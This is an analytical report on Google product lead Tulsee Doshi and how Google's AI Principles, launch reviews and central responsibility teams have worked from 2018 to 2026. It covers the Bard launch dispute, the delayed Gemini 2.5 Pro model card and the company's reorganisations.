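# Tulsee Doshi on how responsibility work is organised inside Google

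## Who is Tulsee Doshi, and what did Google's AI Principles commit the company to?

Tulsee Doshi is a product manager at Google who leads product for Gemini, the company's family of large AI models. Before that, she spent about five years as head of product for Responsible AI, Google's name for its work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability in AI products. In that job she often explained in public how Google tried to apply its AI Principles, the rules for AI work it issued in June 2018, to products such as YouTube, Gmail and the Pixel phone.

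Doshi has a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford. She started at Google as an intern and went through its Associate Product Manager programme, according to the notes to *People of AI* (2023), a Google podcast. Product School's *Tulsee Doshi*, a short instructor biography, also lists Apple among her former employers. She worked on YouTube's recommendations and then became product lead for ML fairness, the practice of making machine-learning products work well for all groups of users without excluding or stereotyping any. She still had that title in October 2019, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Tulsee Doshi* (2019). By October 2021 she was head of product for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, a post she held at least until December 2023. By May 2025 she was leading product for the Gemini models, according to TBPN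 Digest's *Google IO 2025* (2025), a summary of an interview from that month.

Her exact rank today is slightly unclear. In May, Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026) introduced her as "product VP". Her author page on the company blog, Google's *Tulsee Doshi*, still listed her as Senior Director and Head of Product for the Gemini Model in late November 2026, the same rank as in AI Inside's January podcast episode, *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi* (2026). She may have been promoted without the blog being updated, but the employer's page is better evidence than a magazine's introduction, so Senior Director is the safer title. In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations at her unit, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, including Gemini development, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot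 Hassabis in top science role* (2026).

### What a product manager sees

A product manager decides which problems a product should solve and in what order, and gets the people who build it to agree on when a version is good enough to release. Product managers are usually responsible for the result but have no authority over the people who produce it. Researchers develop methods, engineers build and maintain the system, and reviewers judge projects that others want to launch. Doshi has worked close to all three groups. She co-authored *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Doshi and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper presenting a case study that grew out of the complaint that researchers kept proposing fairness metrics while far fewer people looked at how those metrics performed in deployed products.

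Her own job, though, was to get changes to users. Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Tulsee Doshi, Google Head of Product* credits her with over 30 launches and describes her part in a new centre of more than 100 researchers and engineers as "prioritisation, alignment, and product landings". A landing is a change that reaches a released product. She told the magazine that every team has its own pressures and trade-offs, and that she had learned to work within them. In a 2021 talk, reproduced in DataEthics4All's *Building Responsible & Inclusive Products* (2021), she said that research methods often fail the first time a team tries them in a product. When that happens, a product manager has to delay the launch or go ahead without the fix.

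Doshi also worked on a central team, which serves the whole company with research, tools, advice or reviews and owns no product. A product team consists of the managers, engineers and designers who build and launch one product, and it decides what goes into the next version. In slides hosted by Japan's communications ministry, Google described how it applied the AI Principles: a central Responsible Innovation team led evaluations and gave guidance, product areas ran their own processes to suit their needs, and a council of senior executives handled sensitive cases and technology that might affect several product areas. Doshi's organisation was a different central team, which built tools and worked with product teams on specific problems. Her position matters for everything she says about influence, because she could offer YouTube or Pixel a method and help install it, but their teams decided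 what went into the product and launched it.

### The AI Principles of 2018

Google's AI Principles, the rules Doshi worked under, came out of a dispute over a military contract. In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). A dozen employees then resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a petition. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, 2018, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*). Pichai published the AI Principles six days later.

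The document covered far more than weapons. In the post, *AI at Google: our principles*, Google promised to assess AI applications against seven objectives:

1. "Be socially beneficial." Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
2. "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias."
3. "Be built and tested for safety." This included cautious design and, in appropriate cases, trials in constrained environments and monitoring after release.
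4. "Be accountable to people." Users would get appropriate chances to give feedback, receive explanations and appeal, and humans would keep appropriate control.
5. "Incorporate privacy design principles." Google mentioned notice, consent and control over data.
6. "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence."
7. "Be made available for uses that accord with these principles." Here Google would weigh a technology's main purpose, its uniqueness, the scale of its use, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something to order.

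Below these stood four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people;
- tools for surveillance that breaks international norms;
- anything built for a purpose at odds with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

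These exclusions were less absolute than they appeared. Google could still pursue a technology that risked overall harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The surveillance clause depended on norms that Google did not name. The weapons clause was the firmest, but it depended on a technology's "principal purpose", and Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The list in the 2024 version of Google's *AI Principles* ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

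Google called the seven principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The post named nobody to apply them and set no consequence for a breach. The next day, The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) criticised the policy as broad, with too much "wiggle room", and Castelino doubted whether the principles could hold the company to account. The text justified those doubts, but whether Google deserved them depends on what it set up afterwards to apply the principles.

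### What "unfair bias" leaves open

The second principle was the closest to Doshi's work, and it shows how few questions such a text settles for a team with a launch date. Google acknowledged that distinguishing fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and differs across cultures. It committed to "seek to avoid" unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief.

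A team that wants to comply has to work out the rest. It must choose which of these groups to test for, though it may well not know its users' income or religion. It must also pick a measure of unfairness and decide how large a gap between groups is too large to ship. Because the principle only promises to "seek to avoid" unfairness, a team that tried and fell short has arguably kept the promise. In *Fairness Indicators*, Xu and Doshi (2019) tied Google's new software of that name, which compares a model's error rates across groups, to the second principle. The software can show a gap, but somebody still has to decide whether it should delay the launch.

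Two of Doshi's examples show that the same principle can allow very different fixes. Gmail's Smart Reply, which proposes short answers to an email, had treated an engineer as a man. Google removed all gendered suggestions rather than try to make the guesses more accurate. Google Translate had a related problem with sentences such as "Casey is my friend", because Spanish requires either *amigo* or *amiga* and the English doesn't indicate which. In that case, Google displayed both forms and let the user choose. Both fixes fit the principle, but neither could have been derived from it. In the captions of her 2019 talk on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, Doshi says that the Translate fix worked only for single words and in a few languages. The principle doesn't specify whether such a partial fix is good enough to release.

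Doshi has acknowledged how general the principles are. In *Meet the Googlers working to ensure tech is for everyone*, an interview on Google's own blog, she asked, "How does one define what is fair?" In 2021 she called the principles "very generic" and said they did not prescribe how to do anything, but gave the company a "shared vocabulary" for what it expected of a product before launch. When an audience member objected that people may use the same vague word to mean different things, she agreed and said Google was adding case studies and training, and working out with teams such as YouTube, Photos and Pixel what each term meant for their product. Her description of the principles is more modest than "concrete standards", and more believable. It also places the real decisions outside the published text, with product teams, their advisers and the people who ran AI Principles reviews, the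 internal assessments that could approve a project, set conditions or block it.

### The rewrite of February 2025

Google replaced the text in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a post that also presented its annual report on the subject, Google gave three reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization now published common frameworks, and democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post's three new tenets were bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The post did not mention that Google had removed the list of excluded applications.

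The full text, Google's *AI Principles*, compares with the old one as follows.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same test, under "Bold innovation" |
| Unfair bias | A principle of its own, with a list of sensitive characteristics | The phrase "avoid unfair bias" in a point about testing and safeguards |
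| Accountability | Feedback, explanations, appeal, human control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback; nothing on explanations or appeal |
| Privacy | A principle of its own, with notice and consent | A short point that also covers security and intellectual property |
| Weapons and surveillance | Google will not design or deploy the kinds described | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Something oversight should "align with" |

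Google kept some older ideas in the announcement. It said it would still weigh benefits against risks case by case and consider whether a customer wanted custom development or a widely available tool. It also pointed to product policies and terms of use that forbid, for example, illegal use. The new principles were unchanged on Google's *Our AI Principles* page in December 2025, and on a policy page Google describes its 2026 progress report as an account of how it applies them.

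The change mattered in practice for military work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes wording that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told her that this does not bind the Pentagon. Close to 600 employees had signed a letter of protest when news of the deal leaked, but management did not change course. Lawyers could dispute whether the 2018 weapons clause covers a general-purpose model, but if the clause had still been in place, Google would have had to argue that it does not.

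The loss is smaller for fairness, because the old principle already left the hard choices to the teams. Google removed the separate fairness heading and a list of groups. Someone in Doshi's former job could have pointed to both when a product team asked why it should spend another month on testing.

### How far to trust the record

Doshi's account of all this comes from a few talks and interviews of uneven quality. The best text is her May 2019 talk at I/O, Google's developer conference, which she gave with Jacqueline Pan, the lead program manager for ML fairness. The VoiceTube captions are clean, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) provides an outside digest to check them against.

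The October 2021 talk is the most useful on how the work is organised, but also the worst preserved. Its transcript was made by software and has "model cars" for "model cards", which are short public documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Its figures are also unreliable. In 2019 Doshi described a Google model that scores comments for toxicity from zero to one and had given the harmless sentence "I am gay" 0.86. The 2021 transcript has "24" as the score for the same sentence. Her argument can still be followed in that transcript, but the 2019 captions are the better source for numbers.

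The Analytics India Magazine interview is undated. It mentions Real Tone, a Pixel camera project for darker skin that Google launched in October 2021, as a feature of the latest model, so it probably dates from the following months. Much of it is paraphrase, and it gives figures such as the 30 launches without any outside check.

All of these, like the 2023 podcast, come from years when Doshi ran the programme and spoke for it, mostly to friendly listeners. The 2021 host told her that Google was doing "a great job" and chose not to raise what the transcript calls a "controversial topic". The successes she claims therefore need support from other sources, but her admissions need less, because she had no reason to invent them. She admitted, for example, that the principles are generic and that model cards were "a lot harder to build" than Google had expected.

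Since 2025 interviewers have mostly asked Doshi about models. Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* (2026) covers topics from the cost of running Gemini 3.5 Flash to AI welfare. Fast Company Middle East did ask about the tension between safety and product quality, and she described a spectrum from declining to answer, to giving a nuanced answer, to giving one that "maybe goes too far". Like a product manager, she treated safety as a balance to adjust in the product. She did not discuss reviews or central teams in that interview, and the Pentagon agreement did not come up, though it had been public for some weeks.

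## How does a review under the AI Principles decide whether a product launches?

An AI Principles review usually ends with a list of changes that a team should make before launch. Outright refusals happen too, but Google has described only a handful. Doshi went through the steps near the end of her 2021 talk, in the part of the DataEthics4All transcript that deals with accountability:

1. Reviewers sort the incoming requests and identify which principles each project touches.
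2. They look up precedents, meaning earlier decisions on similar projects.
3. They ask Google's own experts on privacy, security and fairness.
4. They evaluate the product against metrics.
5. They consult outside advisers while the product team makes changes to reduce the risks.
6. They approve the project or block it.
7. The decision may become a precedent for later reviews.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes four stages: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Doshi spoke only of requests, but Google says reviewers also look through an ongoing pipeline of research papers, product ideas and other projects, so a project could come under review without its team asking. Google also says, though Doshi did not, that reviewers weigh a technology's potential benefits against its harms and leave some decisions to the council of senior executives.

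Google's sheet also differs in order, placing the adjustments after the decision, though that may only be the page layout. If that is the real order, reviewers approve an idea first and settle the safeguards later, whereas in Doshi's version they judge the corrected product. In practice the difference may be small, because Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists conditional approval as a possible outcome, which also leaves the adjustments until after the decision.

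Reviewers compare risks by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). They start from the "inherent" risk, before any safeguards. They also count the harm of not launching, for instance when a diagnostic tool could reach patients who now have no specialist. Counting this harm is sensible, but it gives every product team an argument for launching.

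### How a case moves up

Google announced a three-level review structure in December 2018, six months after the principles. The Responsible Innovation team ran the daily work and made the first assessment. Its members, some part-time, included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. At the second level, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed technical and product knowledge. The third level was the council of senior executives. 9to5Google noted at the time that Google had not publicly named the leaders or members of these groups.

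Three years later, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) set out the levels differently, and the senior experts no longer had a level of their own. The first level consisted of the product teams, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second contained the Responsible Innovation team, which had started with half a dozen full-time employees, and separate review bodies for areas such as Cloud, Health and hardware. The top level was the executive council, by then called the Advanced Technology Review Council.

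A case goes to the council if it is especially complex, would set a precedent or affects several product areas. Custom AI systems that Cloud builds for customers also need unanimous approval from four senior executives, who can escalate a case. In 2021 the council let research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, continue "cautiously" but ruled that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. LaMDA, Google's conversational model, had gone through eleven separate reviews by the end of 2022.

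The council could therefore make rules that bound the whole company. But its members were senior product, research and business executives, so the people who made the final decision on a risky product also had to care about its commercial success.

### Facial recognition as a precedent

Google likens its use of precedent to case law. Its best-known decision concerns a general-purpose facial recognition API, an interface that would have let other developers build Google's technology into their own software and use it for anything from sorting family photos to following people through a city.

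In 2018 Cloud's product reviewers proposed that Google not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The executive council agreed and advised the team to concentrate on narrow uses, which gave the team an idea of what sort of product might be approved. Cloud later developed a tightly restricted tool for recognising celebrities and released it with the council's approval.

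Cloud also made its decisions on credit in stages. In 2019 its product committee considered a tool for judging creditworthiness and decided that, with the data and technology then available, it could disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee reaffirmed this in mid-2020. Another Cloud committee then turned down many requests for custom credit systems, and Cloud paused all such work until it could reduce the risks. In both cases Google gave up possible business, which is the best evidence that a review can stop a project.

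Outsiders know Google's decisions mostly from a paragraph or two in its own reports, whereas the parties in a court case can read earlier judgments and argue from them. The celebrity tool is a partial exception, because Google's one-page summary links to the executive summary of a human rights assessment by BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights.

In 2018 Google promised an external advisory group as an outside check, and it set one up the following spring. It dissolved the council 10 days later, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*. The council never held its first meeting. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that it would have spent a whole day of that meeting on a "stress test" of Google's proposed facial recognition policy.

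### How many reviews, and with what result

Google counted more than 100 reviews by December 2018. It reported "hundreds" for 2022 and more than 500 for 2023, more than double the previous year's total, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). That would put 2022 at around 250 or fewer, yet Google's 2022 post mentions "thousands" of reviews since 2019. The larger figure may include reviews by Cloud and other product areas, or short consultations, but Google doesn't explain it.

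Most projects pass. In 2018 Google said that most cases had fitted the principles, that it had modified some, such as research on visual speech recognition, and that it had held back a small number. In 2022 it said that reviewers approved the majority for launch if the team applied their suggestions. Google did not say in either year how many projects it had blocked, and there appears to be no published count elsewhere, so the public cannot tell how often reviewers stop a project. Even a count would leave out the doubtful ideas that some teams drop before asking for a review.

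The conditions are better documented. Reviewers consistently ask the team to publish a data card for a dataset or a model card for a model. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how its makers tested it. The number of reviews that led to such a card rose by 68% in the year before the 2022 post.

Another frequent condition is ProFair (proactive product fairness) testing. Testers from the Responsible Innovation team look for ways unfair bias might make a product work badly for some users. Three of them explained in an interview with Google that they bring social and cultural knowledge the product's developers may lack, and that they try to do so well before launch. The number of ProFair consultations doubled in the year before the 2022 post.

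Volunteers, who could spend up to a fifth of their working hours on such projects, provided much of the extra capacity. A programme of trained advisers who supported the ProFair team grew from 75 people at the end of 2021 to 423 a year later, in 98 offices. Google therefore had testers in many countries, but it has published little about what they found or how often a product team rejected their advice.

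### One project from request to conditions

The clearest documented case is a dataset that researchers on the Google Translate team built to measure gender errors. Software that translates one sentence at a time often lacks the context to identify whom a text is about. Spanish can leave out the pronoun, for example, so the software must select "he" or "she" in English without that context. The team wanted to test a newer model that also used the surrounding sentences.

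The researchers applied for an AI Principles review themselves and asked for fairness testing as well. Reviewers and testers then examined three of their choices:

- **Source.** The team had used Wikipedia biographies, which are well written and full of pronouns.
- **Balance.** It had aimed for equal numbers of women and men, and acknowledged that Wikipedia had fewer biographies of non-binary people.
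- **Coverage.** It had chosen people from 90 countries, so that the test would include non-Western names.

The reviewers recommended a data card, citing the principle on accountability. The researchers also decided to release the dataset publicly, in line with the principle on scientific excellence. When they compared models on the dataset, the newer model made 67% fewer gender errors than the older ones.

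This example shows the steps working as Doshi described them, but Google chose it, and it was an easy case. The team already wanted to reduce bias, there was no consumer launch to delay, and the main condition was a document.

Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, was a harder case. Reviewers saw that users could make deepfakes, pornography or demeaning stereotypes with it, and Google at first blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, partly because competitors' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed images of people if their faces were not photorealistic, but did not release the model to the public in 2022, because tests had shown a bias towards lighter skin and stereotyped professions.

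A year later Google weighed the deepfake risk of photorealistic people against the benefit to small businesses and creators, and decided to offer image generation with filters and strict testing. So a refusal can be provisional. New evidence loosened the first rule, but user pressure and competitors' example were there from the start, and Google's account doesn't show how much each counted.

Reviewers also had to work out which international norms the surveillance clause of the 2018 principles referred to. In 2022, after working with BSR, Google settled on four minimum tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers tried out the new guidelines on Dynamic World, a satellite-based map of land cover. They asked what the data was for and who would use it, then what safeguards it needed.

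### Who can start a review, and does it bind anyone?

Any team "can request" a review before launch, Google wrote in 2022, but its documents are less clear about whether a team has to. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. The exceptions were research papers, Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. The council's 2021 rule on language models was another exception, and by the end of 2023 Google said it reviewed all generative AI projects.

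The launch of Bard, Google's first public chatbot of the ChatGPT era, tested whether a review could delay a product that executives badly wanted. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". In December Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her team that compromises might be necessary. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. A product still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness.

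In March 2023 members of her team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. She replied that the decision was not hers alone: she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The New York Times also reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop a chatbot that month, in an article excerpted in the blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*

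In both Gennai's account and her critics', reviewers objected and the product launched anyway. If her account is right, the case went up to senior leaders, much as Google's structure provided. The reviewers' finding was advice, and the people above them could accept the risk.

Doshi discussed Bard that November in a statement to a US Senate forum (Doshi, 2023, *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*). She said that hundreds of employees had volunteered before its release to try to make it break Google's policies, and that Google had restricted Bard's use of "I" to make it seem less like a person. She called the review process "scalable and repeatable". She did not mention the reviewers' objection, which had been public since April.

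### The argument over internal review

Google's reasons for reviewing its own products are timing and knowledge. Marian Croak, who led the Responsible AI organisation, and Gennai argued on the Google blog in January 2023 that nobody could apply principles to a technology as new as AI without a strong internal structure, because many of its risks were still undefined. Internal reviewers can see a product while it is still easy to change, and Google says early fixes save engineers from expensive repairs after launch. Croak and Gennai added that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products".

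Critics dispute that last claim. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who became president of the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that ethics work would fail unless it took precedence over profit and growth. Current and former employees said that Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Others at the company thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

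A shareholder proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) asked Alphabet to make its board's Audit and Compliance Committee responsible for ensuring "complete implementation" of the AI Principles. The company would still have overseen itself, but through directors rather than the executives who launch products.

Google is right that early access matters, and an outside body would struggle to examine hundreds of unreleased projects a year. The translation dataset is a good example of what internal advice can do. But early access doesn't help when reviewers and executives disagree, and the Bard case suggests that the executives then win. Publishing the number of refusals and overruled objections would let outsiders judge how often that happens without exposing product secrets.

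### Launch reviews in 2025 and 2026

Google has since folded this work into its general procedures for launching products. It moved the Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office in 2022, began tying AI reviews to company-wide risk management in 2023, and broke up the team in 2024. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes separate launch requirements for models and applications. A model must meet criteria for safety, privacy and security, and its developers must document how they trained it. An application's requirements depend on its users and what it produces. One that generates audio or video needs a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made, and one for minors may need parental supervision. Executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. Google continues to check for problems after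 launch.

Gemini also goes through review at Google DeepMind. In a filing with the OECD, Google (2025) described a Responsibility and Safety Council that comments on new capabilities during development and later examines the model's test results. The council's decisions "inform releases". In February 2026, Google's *Progress Report* described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". Google doesn't explain how the forum and the earlier council are related. Applications built on the models go through central expert risk reviews and various other forums.

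The reviewers' questions have changed too. Google tested Gemini 3 against its content policies and against "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risks, for example by helping with cyberattacks or manipulating its users. It published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and had outside firms, including Apollo Research, assess it.

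Outsiders can therefore learn more about how a Gemini model was tested than they could about most of the old AI Principles reviews. They learn less about the launch decision. Google's description of the forum doesn't list its members or mention any release that it refused or delayed. Doshi is now head of product for Gemini, whose releases need the forum's approval.

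## How does a central responsibility team work with product teams?

A central responsibility team at Google mostly has to persuade product teams, since they decide what goes into their products. Doshi's fullest accounts of this work date from after February 2021, when Google put its responsible AI research and engineering under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering.

*Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021) introduced Croak as the founder of a new centre within Google Research. She had previously worked on keeping Google's services reliable and on public Wi-Fi for India's railways. According to Fortune (2021), she would report to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Doshi was her partner on the product side, and together they brought more than 100 researchers and engineers into one organisation.

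Pairing an engineering lead with a product lead is meant to get research into products rather than leave it as a paper. An engineering lead can hire researchers, judge whether a method is sound and keep the resulting software working, but is less likely to know which product team has a launch in three months and could use the method. Doshi handled that side of the work. Croak wanted research to inform the engineers' work, but she also promised to support pure research, which a product lead with launches to deliver might be tempted to put off.

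Croak expected friction. At an earlier employer she had worked on internet telephony, which brought fast-moving internet engineers together with colleagues who were "very methodical and disciplined". She remembered "huge conflicts" between the two groups that settled over time.

Croak also took over during a dispute. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics research together. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reports that Google terminated both, months apart, after a disagreement over their paper on large language models, and notes that Google disputes this account. Gebru had already gone when Croak took over, and Mitchell went soon afterwards.

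Croak then announced that Google would double the ethics team, without giving a timeline or a budget. Meredith Whittaker pointed out that Google had "just very publicly decimated" the group it was promising to enlarge. A year later, some former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress. Jana (2022) wrote in *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog, that Croak's centre and the Responsible Innovation team had more than 200 people combined. Because that figure covers two teams, it doesn't show whether Google doubled the ethics team.

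### Five kinds of help

Doshi told Analytics India Magazine that the Responsible AI organisation supported product teams in five ways:

- It raised awareness and set goals, for which the AI Principles were the starting point.
- It turned what it learned into tools, guidance and case studies, and released many of them to outside developers.
- It gave hands-on support. Teams could bring questions to regular office hours, and central researchers joined some of them to solve problems and do applied research.
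- It had review forums, in particular the AI Principles reviews.
- It brought in other perspectives, by giving teams ways to consult employees and outside experts during design and development.

This list covers more than Doshi's own unit. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team ran the central reviews, though Jana writes that the two teams often worked together. A product team could therefore ask one group for help and have the other judge the result. That makes it easier to admit a problem early, because the person who hears about it won't rule on the launch. But the people who know a product's weak points best may have no say in the decision unless the reviewers consult them.

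Tools can also reach more teams than office hours and joint research, which take up specialists' time. A group of 100 people can't sit with every product team at Google, but once a tool exists, another team can adopt it with little extra work, so Doshi's emphasis on tools makes sense. She said that hundreds of "pipelines", inside and outside Google, used the Responsible AI Toolkit. A pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to running a model in a product. Her figure combines Google's pipelines with those of outside developers, so we can't tell how far the toolkit had spread within the company.

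### Three lessons and an objection

In her October 2021 talk, Doshi drew three lessons from this work: build a shared vocabulary, lower the barriers to entry and create accountability. These lessons roughly follow the course of a project. People need words for a problem before they can agree to work on it, and then they need a practical way to fix it. Someone should check the result before launch.

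The AI Principles supplied the vocabulary, but an audience member objected that people can use the same term to mean different things. This is a practical problem for a central team. If its researchers take "fair" to mean equal error rates across groups, and the product team takes it to mean that few users complain, they can work together for months before discovering the difference.

In the DataEthics4All transcript, Doshi offered case studies, training and product-by-product definitions in reply. She also listed questions she wanted every team to consider, from defining the product to monitoring it after launch. They cover what problem the team is trying to solve and for whom, how it collected the training data, how it trained, tested and deployed the model, how it monitors the model, and what the model's limitations are.

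These questions are more useful than a definition because a team can't answer them by repeating the word "fair", but they don't establish how good an answer has to be. If each product defines its terms separately, YouTube and Pixel may also arrive at workable meanings of fairness that don't match. Croak had described the same difficulty across the whole field when she took over: "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Doshi's reply helps people within one product team understand each other, but it is less helpful to a central team that has to compare products.

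To her, lowering barriers meant that a product team shouldn't need its own fairness researchers to make an improvement, and accountability meant the review process. She called the vocabulary and the techniques "proactive" and the reviews "reactive". A central team needs both, because without reviews a product manager in a hurry can ignore the office hours and the tools without consequence. If most product reviews were voluntary, as the two employees told Bloomberg, this check was weaker than her talk suggested.

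### Model cards, from paper to toolkit

Doshi described a cycle that turns research into tools other teams can use. Researchers develop a method and a product team tries it. It often fails, so they revise it until it works in that product, and the central team then packages it as a tool. Google's work on toxicity classifiers and model cards went through this cycle.

Model cards, one of the central team's best-known tools, came from a paper that Doshi dated to 2018. Mitchell, its lead author, and Gebru, a co-author, were the two researchers whose departures had caused the turmoil. Doshi said the cards would allow an honest conversation about a model with colleagues, potential users, academics and regulators.

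Google ran into difficulty when it tried the cards on real products. Doshi said the central team had to learn how to help product teams get the different pieces of documentation in place. She didn't go into detail, but her list of questions suggests why this was hard. A product manager may know the intended users, the people who collected the data may know where it came from, and an engineer may have the test results. Somebody has to gather all this while the team is trying to launch.

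Once the central team understood the work better, it built the Model Card Toolkit, software that makes a card easier to write. Google released the toolkit to outside developers and also used it internally, where AI Principles reviewers often asked for a card as a condition of approval. Product teams and executives still chose when to publish a card.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card

In April 2025 that choice became an issue for Doshi's own product. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but had not published a model card. Doshi, by then head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card later, according to Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), a summary of the TechCrunch article. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card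 either, and Google had sped up its releases to keep pace with the industry.

The explanation has some merit. A card for a model that is still changing may soon be out of date, and a missing card doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests. But people were already using the model, and in 2021 Doshi had listed potential users among the people a card is for. Users can't take a model's limitations into account if the card appears after they have started using the model.

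Critics argued that Google had also broken its promises. It had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and had made a further commitment at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, found such delays "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made these promises voluntarily. Google's spokesperson didn't address whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model. The British institute had received earlier Gemini models.

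Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It published a six-page card within weeks of the release and promised a longer technical report with the final version, which followed in June. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quotes Bankston, who called the card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

The dispute depended largely on what counts as a release. In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google and asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Under that definition, Google could no longer postpone a model's safety report by calling the model experimental. The lawmakers also wanted a fixed timeline for safety reports, the names of all outside testers, and the dates of their tests.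 OpenAI had also relied on a label when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

Google partly met the lawmakers' requests with Gemini 3 by naming some of its outside testers. The episode still complicates Doshi's 2021 account, which attributed the trouble with model cards to a lack of tools and know-how. By 2025 Google had the toolkit and years of practice, and the head of product for Gemini had spent five years promoting responsible AI. The card was still late, which suggests the main obstacle was that Google prioritised releasing the model quickly.

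### Where Google has put its central teams

Google has moved its central responsibility teams repeatedly since Croak's appointment. Trust and Safety is the central department that deals with harmful content and misuse. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy.

| Date | Team | New place |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI researchers and engineers | One centre in Google Research |
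| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Compliance office, within global affairs |
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation team | Broken up, with some of its work going to Trust and Safety |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Other responsibility teams | Trust and Safety |
| September 2026 | About 90 people working on AI responsibility at Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

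Google broke up the team in January 2024, the same month that Pichai put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for the year. Gennai no longer led the team, and some employees wondered whether Google could live up to Pichai's goal, according to the press report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*, a machine-made summary of the report, adds that the company's reason was to bring the work "to the center of trust and safety efforts". Google hadn't told some employees who would handle the reviews.

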